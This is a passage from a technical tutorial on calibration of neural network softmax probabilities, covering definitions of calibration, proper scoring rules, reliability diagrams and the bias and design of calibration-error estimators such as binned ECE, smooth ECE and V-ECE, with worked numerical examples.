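# Calibration of softmax probabilities in neural networks, and what happens when they are averaged over slices, patches or models

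## Softmax outputs and what calibration means

A neural network classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to one of a hundred kinds of object, or a slice of a CT scan to "bleeding" or "no bleeding". It also outputs one number per class. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so they look like probabilities, and people treat them that way. This is justified if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a probability of 90% happen 90% of the time, events to which it gives 20% happen 20% of the time, and so on. Meteorologists were checking rain forecasts for calibration decades before machine learning became a field.

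Calibration matters most when people base decisions on the predicted probability. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, describes a medical imaging workflow in which a physician reviews the images where the network's probability is low. A wrong prediction with a probability of 99% would therefore not be reviewed. The probability used is often an average over several networks or over the slices of one scan, and averaging can produce miscalibrated probabilities even when the individual ones are calibrated.

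### From logits to a predicted class

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For three classes with logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here the first, and that probability, 0.936, is the confidence.

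Only differences between logits count. Adding 10 to all three changes nothing, and a lead of 3 over the second class always means a ratio of e³, about 20 to 1. The scale of the logits, on the other hand, matters a great deal. Doubling them to (8, 2, 0) leaves the predicted class where it was and lifts the confidence to 0.997. Two networks could differ in just this way on every input and have identical accuracy, so accuracy gives no hint as to which of them, if either, has the right probabilities. (Temperature scaling, a common correction after training, works on this same scale by dividing all logits by one fitted number.)

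### Why anyone reads these numbers as probabilities

Softmax turns any three numbers into values that sum to 1. The case for treating these values as probabilities rests on training, which usually minimises the log loss, also known as cross-entropy. For one example, the log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. With the probabilities above, it is 0.07 if the first class is true and 4.07 if the third is.

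Now consider all inputs with the same features x, and suppose that a fraction q of them belong to class 1 and the rest to class 2. Since the inputs are identical, the network must give them all the same probability p for class 1. Its average loss on them is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative of the average loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is zero only at p = q, which is the minimum because the curve bends upwards everywhere. If q is 0.8, the average loss is 0.500 for an output of 0.8, 0.592 for 0.6 and 0.640 for 0.95. With more classes, the average loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the output. The network cannot change the entropy, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

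The log loss of a single example depends only on the probability of the true class. If that is the first class, outputs of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) score the same. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), explains that the loss still distinguishes between such outputs over a population. If the true proportions are (0.8, 0.2, 0), a fifth of the cases belong to the second class, and the second output does worse on those. Its average loss is 0.639, against 0.500 for the first output.

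The true conditional probability minimises the log loss at every x. This result assumes unlimited data, so that the average over the training set equals the average over the population, and a model flexible enough to output the right value at every x separately. Without the second condition, the result can fail badly, even for a method as simple as logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one feature. Half the data belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1; the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. No S-curve has this staircase shape, and the best-fitting one is severely miscalibrated. Logistic regression could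 also fit a flat line at 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but minimising the loss moves the fit away from it.

Real networks are far more flexible than an S-curve, but they are trained on finite data, so we have to test each one on fresh data to find out whether it is calibrated.

### Three strengths of calibration

For a yes-or-no event the definition is short. Write S for the probability that the classifier gives to the event, and Y = 1 if the event happens. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value s that it outputs,

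P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

Calibration describes a long run of cases, so no single forecast can confirm or refute it. For example, Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so these were somewhat too low. It followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is about right.

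With more than two classes, the output is a list of probabilities, and calibration can be defined in several ways. Top-label calibration, or confidence calibration, considers only the predicted class and requires that a fraction p of all predictions made with confidence p be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls this perfect calibration, and most work on neural networks uses this definition. Classwise calibration requires P(Y = k | Sₖ = s) = s for every class k, whether or not k is the predicted class. Full multiclass calibration conditions on the entire list, so among all cases that receive the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three classes should occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists joint, canonical and strong calibration as other names for full multiclass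 calibration.

Full calibration implies the other two. Neither of those implies the other. Suppose a classifier outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every case, while the classes really occur with frequencies 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its confidence is always 0.6 and it is right 60% of the time, so top-label calibration holds. Classwise calibration fails, because the second class gets 0.3 and occurs 10% of the time. The reverse failure takes more arranging. This is the example of Silva Filho and colleagues, with 40 cases in four groups of ten:

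| Output for classes 1, 2, 3 | Cases that belong to classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 gets a probability of 0.4 in the second and third rows, and 8 of those 20 cases, or 40%, belong to it. The frequencies also match the probabilities for every other class and value, so the classifier is classwise calibrated. But its confidence is 0.4 in the first two rows, where the predicted class is correct in 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 cases, or 35%.

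A classifier can have both of the weaker properties without being fully calibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example whose outputs are the six orderings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, all equally common. When it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true distribution is (0, 0.7, 0.3), and when it outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the true distribution is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The second class gets 0.6 in both cases and occurs 60% of the time on average, because the two errors cancel. The errors in the other outputs cancel in the same way, so the classifier has both weaker properties even though all six outputs are wrong.

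With two classes, classwise and full calibration are equivalent. Many papers say that top-label calibration is then equivalent to them too. This is true if accuracy is measured separately for each predicted class, as Wu and Gales (2021) do in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, but not if the classes are pooled. For example, a classifier might be right 80% of the time when it predicts class 1 with confidence 0.7, and 60% of the time when it predicts class 2 with confidence 0.7. If the two predictions are equally common, the pooled accuracy is 70%, which matches the confidence even though the accuracy for each class does not.

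How strong a form of calibration is needed depends on the decision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car whose camera network outputs 0.9 for "no creature" in two situations, with the remaining 0.1 on "person" in one and on "animal" in the other. Top-label calibration treats these outputs as the same, although a driver would treat them differently. Full calibration distinguishes them but is very hard to verify, because with a hundred classes, hardly any two inputs receive the same list of probabilities, which leaves little to average over.

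### Calibrated and useless

Suppose 10% of the patients at a clinic have a disease, and a forecaster gives every patient a 10% probability of having it. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the patients given that probability are ill. But the forecasts don't help decide whom to treat, since they are the same for everyone. If the forecaster must name a class for each patient, it will always be "healthy", which is correct 90% of the time but finds no patient with the disease.

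Calibration therefore differs from accuracy, the share of predicted classes that are correct, and from sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, forecasts near 0 and 1 are sharp and forecasts near the base rate are not. Measuring sharpness requires only the forecasts, whereas measuring calibration also requires the outcomes. Sharpness alone does not make forecasts good, since doubling a network's logits is enough to increase it. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

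### Log loss, Brier score and proper scoring rules

A scoring rule measures both properties together by computing a loss from the reported probabilities and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if any other report gives a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, stress that proper scoring rules give forecasters no incentive to report anything but their honest assessment.

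The derivation above already showed that the log loss is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, which Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. It adds up, over the classes, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a yes-or-no event it is usual to count only the event itself, so that the score is (p − y)². If the true probability is q, the expected score works out as

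(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the first term vanishes only at p = q. The absolute error |p − y| looks just as reasonable and is not proper. With q = 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has 0.30, so this rule favours exaggeration.

The two proper rules differ most on confident errors. If a forecaster gives 0.99 to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The Brier score cannot exceed 1 in this form, but the log loss has no upper limit. A single case with a probability of zero for the true class makes the average log loss infinite.

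Both rules give a worse expected score to a forecaster who knows only the base rate than to a calibrated forecaster who knows more. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, consider two equally large groups in which the event has probability 0.9 and 0.1. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, and so is a forecast of 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The expected Brier score is 0.25 for the constant forecast and 0.09 for the group-specific one.

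A classifier's score alone therefore does not show whether it is calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a classifier for a yes-or-no event is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs (replacing every 0.9 by 0.8, say) would lower its expected loss under a strictly proper rule. Looking at calibration alone can also mislead. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a published correction method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using the outputs of seven networks. The method cut the classwise calibration error by about nine tenths, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled.

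### Reading a reliability diagram

The reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis against its share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, as when only 75% of predictions made with 90% confidence are correct, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gaps between confidence and accuracy in one number.

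Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100 in this way. The bars for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, stayed close to the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its bars fell well short of the diagonal and its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

The pattern changes when the horizontal axis shows the probability of one particular event, such as disease, which can range from 0 to 1. Overconfident forecasts are then too close to 0 or 1. The event happens more often than forecast when the forecast is low and less often when it is high, so the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Underconfident forecasts are too close to the middle, so the points lie below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

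A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions. Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the confidences alongside the diagram. Some authors also plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the average forecast, which can hide miscalibration. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, the event happens for one of four forecasts of 0 and three of four forecasts of 1. With two bins, the centres are 0.25 and 0.75, which match the observed frequencies of 25% and 75%, so the plot looks perfect even though every forecast is off by 25 percentage points.

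### A treatment threshold

Suppose that failing to treat a patient who goes on to have a heart attack is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Treatment is then better whenever the risk exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This rule uses the probability itself, so a good ranking of patients is not enough to apply it. The standard measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has a heart attack received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Doubling every predicted risk below 50% would leave the ranking of those patients, and their AUC, unchanged.

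*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation study of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients almost equally well (AUC 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham). QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, and at the traditional threshold of 20% it would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. At the same threshold, NICE Framingham would select 206, because fewer than 20% of the men it gave a 20% risk developed cardiovascular disease.

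## How calibration error is measured

Calibration error is the average distance between the confidence of a prediction and the true accuracy at that confidence. Nobody can compute it directly, because a network rarely produces the same confidence twice, so there is no group of predictions at 0.8731, for example, whose accuracy one could measure. Researchers usually pool predictions with similar confidence instead, as in a reliability diagram, and this pooling causes most of the problems with calibration measures.

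### The binned estimate

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give the standard recipe for the expected calibration error. Sort the N predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin b, which holds n_b predictions, compute the average confidence conf(b) and the share of correct predictions acc(b). Then average the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

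ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

For example, a model might make 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 48 of the first 60 are right, their accuracy is 80%, so they are overconfident by 10 percentage points. If 26 of the other 40 are right, their accuracy is 65%, so they are underconfident by 5 points. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the predictions, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

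Some authors square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. The result here is 8.4 points. Values from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

The number of bins matters more. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, the average confidence is 78% and the accuracy is 74%, so the ECE is 4 points, because the overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.6 partly cancel. Wu and Gales call agreement in a single bin global calibration, and treat it as the minimum one could require.

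### Errors that cancel within a bin

Cancellation within a bin can only reduce the measured error, because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) use this to prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error. For any set of bins, they also construct a case in which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In that case, the true probability within each bin is far above the classifier's output half the time and far below it the other half.

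The effect is less extreme in real networks, but still visible. Kumar and colleagues took a network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and corrected its confidences using part of the validation images. On 25,000 others, the remaining error was about 2 points when measured with 15 bins, a common choice. Finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as large.

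### Errors that come from chance

Finer bins each hold fewer predictions, so the accuracy in each bin is measured less precisely. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, the share that are correct differs from 90% by an average of 2.4 percentage points. With only 10 predictions, the average difference is 7 points. The ECE uses the absolute difference in each bin, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of canceling. A perfectly calibrated classifier therefore gets an ECE above zero on almost any finite test set.

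Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They drew confidences that mimic those of a 110-layer network on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, and drew the outcomes so that calibration was perfect. Across a million simulated test sets of 200 predictions each, the ECE with 15 bins was systematically well above zero. In further simulations the bias grew as the true calibration error shrank, so it distorts comparisons between well-calibrated methods the most.

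Using more bins reduces cancellation within each bin but increases the error due to chance. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound on the total bias with B bins and n test cases, assuming that the true accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. One part of the bound shrinks like 1/B and the other grows like √(B/n). The B that minimizes the bound grows like the cube root of n. With that choice, the bound shrinks like one over the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many test cases.

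No estimator removes the bias altogether. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun et al., 2026) proves this for a classifier that always outputs 0.5 for an event with an unknown true rate θ. The calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, whose graph has a kink at 0.5. The expected value of any estimator computed from n outcomes is a polynomial in θ, and polynomials have no kinks, so it cannot equal the calibration error for every θ.

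More test data also does not help if the labels are wrong, a common problem in medicine. If an annotator mislabels 10% of the cases in each class, then among patients to whom a classifier correctly assigns a 90% probability of disease, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% will be labeled as having it, and the classifier will appear to be off by 8 percentage points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that even a majority vote of several annotators may not remove this bias.

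### Equal-mass bins and corrections for bias

Bins are usually of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. Modern networks are confident so often that most predictions fall in the top one or two bins, which largely determine the ECE. The other bins hold few predictions and contribute mostly noise. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two kinds on simulated data fitted to ten real image classifiers and found that equal-mass bins gave less bias for every binned estimator they tried.

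This determines where the bin edges go, but not the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues propose the sweep estimator, which increases the number of bins and stops just before accuracy would first fall from one bin to the next. They reason that true accuracy should rise with confidence, so a fall is probably noise.

The debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology, subtracts from each squared gap the amount that chance alone would be expected to contribute:

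Σ_b (n_b / N) · [ (acc(b) − conf(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1) ]

In the example with 60 and 40 predictions, the correction for the predictions at 0.9 is 0.0027, against a squared gap of 0.01. For those at 0.6, the correction is 0.0058, which exceeds the squared gap of 0.0025, so a gap of 5 points among 40 predictions is no more than one would expect from chance. Subtracting the corrections reduces the total from 0.0070 to 0.0030, and its square root from 8.4 to 5.5 points. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses a related estimator to construct a confidence interval for the squared error.

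In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the sweep estimator had about 30% less bias than the debiased one when networks were as miscalibrated as real ones tend to be, but the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated networks. The team also used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods for ten networks. Using the ordinary ECE led to the best method for three networks, and using the sweep estimator did so for seven. Because the true error of a real network is unknown, the team judged which method was best from curves fitted to the data.

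### The worst bin and the other classes

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 10 points in the example, so it shows a very bad bin that an average can hide. It suits settings where a single unreliable range of confidence would be dangerous, but it is even more sensitive to chance than the ECE, because one nearly empty bin can determine the result.

Like top-label calibration, the ECE covers only the predicted class. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a diagnosis system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, and only the 50% is used in the ECE.

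Classwise calibration errors apply the binned calculation to each class's probabilities separately and average the results over the classes. Nixon and colleagues call this the static calibration error when the bins have equal width and the adaptive calibration error when they hold equal numbers of predictions. However, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used implementation of the static error pools the classes before computing the gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency, which lets errors in different classes cancel.

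Pooling predictions across classes can exaggerate the benefit of a correction method, even when only the predicted classes are evaluated. Nixon and colleagues applied histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on held-out data, to an ImageNet network. The ECE fell by 78%, from 6.7 to 1.5 points. When they binned the predictions for each predicted class separately, the error fell by only 19%, from 22.4 to 18.1 points. Both measures include some chance error, and the per-class measure includes more because ImageNet has a thousand classes, but the ECE still showed a much larger improvement.

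Classwise errors can be misleadingly small when there are many classes, because almost all the probabilities are then correctly close to zero. The average error over K classes cannot exceed 2/K, because the probabilities and the outcomes each sum to 1 for every case. With 1,000 classes, this limit is 0.2 percentage points, however bad the classifier is. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. Another remedy is to add up the errors of the classes instead of averaging them.

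### Kernel-based errors and tests

Binning pools two predictions fully if they fall in the same bin and not at all otherwise. A kernel instead gives each pair a weight that declines smoothly as the predictions get further apart. These weights can be used to estimate the true frequency at each prediction, as a weighted average of the outcomes of nearby predictions. Popordanoska and colleagues (2022) built an estimator of this kind that also works on whole lists of class probabilities, which are too spread out for bins. The user still has to choose how fast the weights decline, or set the rate with an automatic rule.

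Widmann and colleagues (2019) found a way to avoid estimating frequencies at all. Consider a yes-or-no event with score S and outcome Y, and call Y − S the residual. If the classifier is calibrated, the residuals average zero at every score. So if one takes two independent cases and multiplies their residuals, the product also averages zero, however close the scores are. The squared kernel calibration error is the average of

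k(S, S′) · (Y − S) · (Y′ − S′)

over pairs of cases, where k is large for similar scores and small for distant ones. If neighbouring predictions tend to err in the same direction, the average is positive. Averaging over all pairs of different test cases estimates this squared quantity without bias. (The pairs must be independent, which slices from one patient are not.) The value depends on the kernel and is not in percentage points, so it is less useful for reporting the size of an error than for testing whether there is one.

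For any measure of calibration error, a simulation can test whether chance alone would explain the measured value. Each run keeps the classifier's probabilities, draws artificial outcomes from them so that calibration holds by construction, and computes the measure. If the value for the real outcomes exceeds 95% of the simulated values from a thousand runs, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A classifier that passes a calibration test may still be miscalibrated, because tests on small datasets detect only large errors. Roelofs and colleagues simulated tests based on the ECE and on their sweep estimator. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases with either measure. With fewer than 500 cases, as in many medical test sets, the tests reliably detected only errors above 10 points.

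### Smooth calibration error

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a classifier's outputs can greatly change its exact calibration error. Suppose an event is certain for half of the cases and impossible for the rest, and a classifier assigns every case a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated. If its output changes to 0.501 for the cases where the event is certain and 0.499 for the others, the calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499. With binning, the result depends on whether a bin edge lies between the two scores.

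The smooth calibration error removes the jump. The ordinary and smooth calibration errors are both the largest possible average of w(S) · (Y − S), where w is a function of the score S with values between −1 and 1. The ordinary error allows any such function, and the average is largest when w is 1 where scores are too low and −1 where they are too high. The smooth error allows only functions whose slope stays between −1 and 1. In the example, w can then differ by at most 0.002 between 0.499 and 0.501, so the error is about 0.0005.

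Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) developed a practical variant called smooth ECE. It spreads each residual over nearby scores with a bell curve, adds up the curves, and divides the total area between the sum and zero by the number of cases. The method sets the width of the bell curve equal to the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to choose a width. Because of the smoothing, the result no longer estimates the average gap.

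Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, use a similar idea to train networks. A tiny change in confidence usually leaves a prediction in the same bin, so the bin assignment provides no gradient for training. They instead assign each prediction partly to every bin, but mostly to the nearest. Adding smooth calibration losses of this kind when training a CIFAR-100 network cut its ECE by 82%, with a 0.7% relative drop in accuracy.

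### V-ECE: measuring through a recalibration function

If every score were replaced with the true frequency among the cases that receive it, the expected value of a proper loss would fall by an amount that measures the calibration error. In the running example, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.65 would lower the Brier score by 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007, which is the average squared gap between score and frequency.

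The true frequencies are unknown, but calibration error can be estimated by fitting a recalibration function g on part of the test set and measuring how much it lowers the loss on the rest. An imperfect g lowers the loss by less than the true frequencies would, so on average the estimate is never above the true error. The binned ECE tends to overestimate it because it uses the same outcomes to set the frequencies and to measure the gaps.

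The Brier score leads to squared gaps, but most people want the average absolute gap. Berta and colleagues estimate it with a loss that changes with the score. For a yes-or-no event, S is the predicted probability, g(S) is the recalibrated probability, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each held-out case contributes Y − S if g(S) is above S, or S − Y if g(S) is below S, and the estimate is the average over all cases.

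In the running example, suppose g correctly places the true rate below 0.9 for one group and above 0.6 for the other. The estimate is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 8 points, even if g is wrong about how far away the true rates are. If g wrongly places the rate below 0.6 for the second group, that group's term changes sign and the estimate falls to 4 points. So g only has to get the direction right, and a mistake changes the estimate little where the true gap is small. The same method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, here 6 points and 2 points.

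By default, V-ECE fits temperature scaling and then improves on it with boosted decision trees. It does this five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the data, and sets the final estimate to zero if it is negative.

To test V-ECE against known calibration errors, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 344 real classifiers for tabular data from the CalArena benchmark, fitted a separate model of how the outcomes depend on the predictions, and drew new outcomes from that model. With two classes, most estimators that reuse the test outcomes overestimated the absolute error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the V-ECE variants. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators on all three errors measured, and the kernel estimator of Popordanoska and colleagues overestimated the error in 99% of trials.

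V-ECE's advantage is smaller with two classes. In that case, the ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins showed no statistically significant difference from the default V-ECE in estimating the absolute error, and it takes far less computing. V-ECE also tends to underestimate the error. Its typical estimate was 84% of the true absolute error with two classes and about 72% with more. For the squared error, the figures were 37% and 30%. The "true" errors come from a fitted model, and all the data were tabular, so the figures may differ for images.

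### Truthful errors

The binned ECE can give wrong probabilities a lower error than the true ones, which is a flaw in a measure used to choose models. Suppose 1,000 cases have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster reports the true probability of each case, and another reports 0.5 for every case. Both are calibrated. With ten bins, the first gets an average ECE of about 3.2 points because each bin holds only about 100 cases. The second gets about 1.3 points because all 1,000 cases fall in one bin.

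Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value on any finite test set. For a yes-or-no event, they get a truthful measure by adding up the residuals in each bin and squaring the sums:

(1/n²) · Σ_b ( Σ_{i in b} (sᵢ − yᵢ) )²

To see why this works, write qᵢ for the true probability of case i and split each residual into sᵢ − qᵢ, the error in the report, and qᵢ − yᵢ, which is pure chance. The chance parts average zero and are independent, so the cross terms vanish when one squares the sum and takes the average. The expected value is

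(1/n²) · Σ_b ( Σ_{i in b} (sᵢ − qᵢ) )² + (1/n²) · Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

The forecaster cannot affect the second term. The first term is never negative, and it is zero if every reported probability is the true one. This argument holds only if the bins do not depend on the outcomes, and the sweep estimator's bins do. In the example with 1,000 cases, the expected value is 0.00017 for the true probabilities and 0.00025 for the constant 0.5, so the true probabilities now correctly receive the lower value.

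Averaging this measure over the classes gives a truthful classwise error. Top-label calibration needs an extra step because a forecaster can change which class counts as the prediction. Suppose there are ten classes and the most likely one has a true probability of 0.5. If the forecaster reports 0.1 for every class, the prediction can move to a class whose true probability is 0.1. Whether the prediction is correct then varies less from case to case, and the measured error falls from 0.25/n to 0.09/n, where n is the size of the test set. Lu and colleagues prevent this by adding the classification error rate divided by n, a term that shrinks to zero as the test set grows.

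The test used CIFAR-100 and 40 training runs of one small network, which was saved at many stages and temperature-scaled each time. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the classification error on 5,000 test images. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the saved networks in the same order as their error rates.

| Measure | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
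| ECE | 0.972 | −0.009 | −0.277 |
| Corrected top-label error | 0.998 | 0.691 | 0.272 |
| Truthful classwise error | 0.994 | 0.887 | 0.884 |

The number of bins used to compute the ECE determines whether more accurate networks look better or worse calibrated. The high value for 2,000 bins is not a reason to use that many, because each bin then holds only 2.5 images on average and the ECE is mostly noise. The classwise error depends much less on the number of bins, and the corrected top-label error falls between the two in this respect.

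For calibrated classifiers, the expected value of the truthful classwise error is the Brier score divided by a constant. This error agrees with accuracy because it behaves like a proper score, so on a test set of fixed size it does not isolate calibration. Lu and colleagues limit their guarantee about rankings to classifiers that are already close to calibrated, and warn that language models may not be close to calibrated after their final stages of training.

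### Splitting a proper score into three parts

If a proper score mixes calibration with other qualities, it helps to know exactly what the mixture contains. Take a yes-or-no event and define three probabilities for each case. S is the score that the classifier reports. C is the true frequency of the event among all cases with that score. Q is the true probability given all the features of the case. The error of the score is then a sum of three steps:

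S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y)

Square both sides and average over all cases. Q − Y averages zero among cases with the same features, and the other two steps are fixed once the features are known, so the products that involve Q − Y vanish. C is the average of Q among cases with the same score, so C − Q averages zero among them, and its product with S − C vanishes too. What remains is

E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)]

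The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is the grouping loss, which arises because cases with different true probabilities get the same score. The third is the uncertainty that remains even if you know the true probability given the features.

The two groups from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, with true rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and a constant score of 0.5, illustrate the three terms. The score is calibrated, so the first term, the calibration error, is zero. The grouping loss is the average of (0.5 − 0.9)² and (0.5 − 0.1)², which is 0.16. The remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both groups. The terms add up to the Brier score, 0.25. If the constant score were 0.7, the calibration error would be 0.04 and the Brier score 0.29, with the other two terms unchanged.

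Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that the same split holds for every proper loss, with the squared distances replaced by the extra expected loss from reporting one probability when another is true. For the log loss, the constant score of 0.5 has a total loss of 0.693, the sum of a grouping loss of 0.368 and a remaining uncertainty of 0.325.

Recalibration can remove only the first term. It gives all cases with the same score the same new score, so it cannot separate the two groups. Reducing the grouping loss requires a different classifier, and reducing the last term requires better features, such as an additional blood test. The grouping loss is hard to measure because Q is unknown. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest replacing Q with a more powerful reference model, but the accuracy of that model then limits the accuracy of the estimate.

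### Choosing a measure

The log loss or the Brier score is better for comparing models. When models use the same data and features, the remaining uncertainty is the same for all of them, so any difference in expected score comes from calibration error and grouping loss. If the models will be recalibrated before use, it makes sense to compare their scores after recalibration, which will remove much of the calibration error.

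The ECE does not include the grouping loss, and a constant forecast at the base rate can get the best score. Even when networks are compared on calibration alone, their ranking depends on how the error is computed. Nixon and colleagues ranked ten networks of the same design with many versions of the calibration error, varying the bins, the classes included and the way of averaging. The average rank correlations between versions were only 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, and 0.11 to 0.35 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A ranking based on one version could therefore often have been different with another.

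The ECE and its relatives are more useful for describing a single model. Equal-mass bins are a sensible default for a statement such as "confidence is off by about 5 points", reported with the number of bins, the number of test cases and a reliability diagram. A bias correction is worthwhile when there are few test cases or the error is small. V-ECE is most useful when all the class probabilities matter. A statistical test is more informative than the error estimate alone for finding out whether a model is miscalibrated at all.

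When a decision depends on one class, as in the example of the aggressive cancer, the most relevant measure is the calibration error of that class's probability. If the decision has a fixed threshold, such as treatment above a 20% risk, the probabilities also need to be well calibrated near 20%, which a small average error does not guarantee. A reliability diagram for that class shows whether they are.

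## Why trained networks report the wrong probabilities

With unlimited training data, a network minimizes the log loss by outputting the true probabilities. Real training sets are finite, and a large network can classify almost every example in them correctly. After that, raising its confidence keeps lowering the training loss even though the network will still make mistakes on new data, so it usually becomes overconfident. Several common training techniques lower confidence, however, and some of the most accurate recent image networks are underconfident.

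### How confidence outgrows accuracy

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the lead of the true class, which is its logit minus the other class's logit. If the lead is m, the true class gets the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the log loss is

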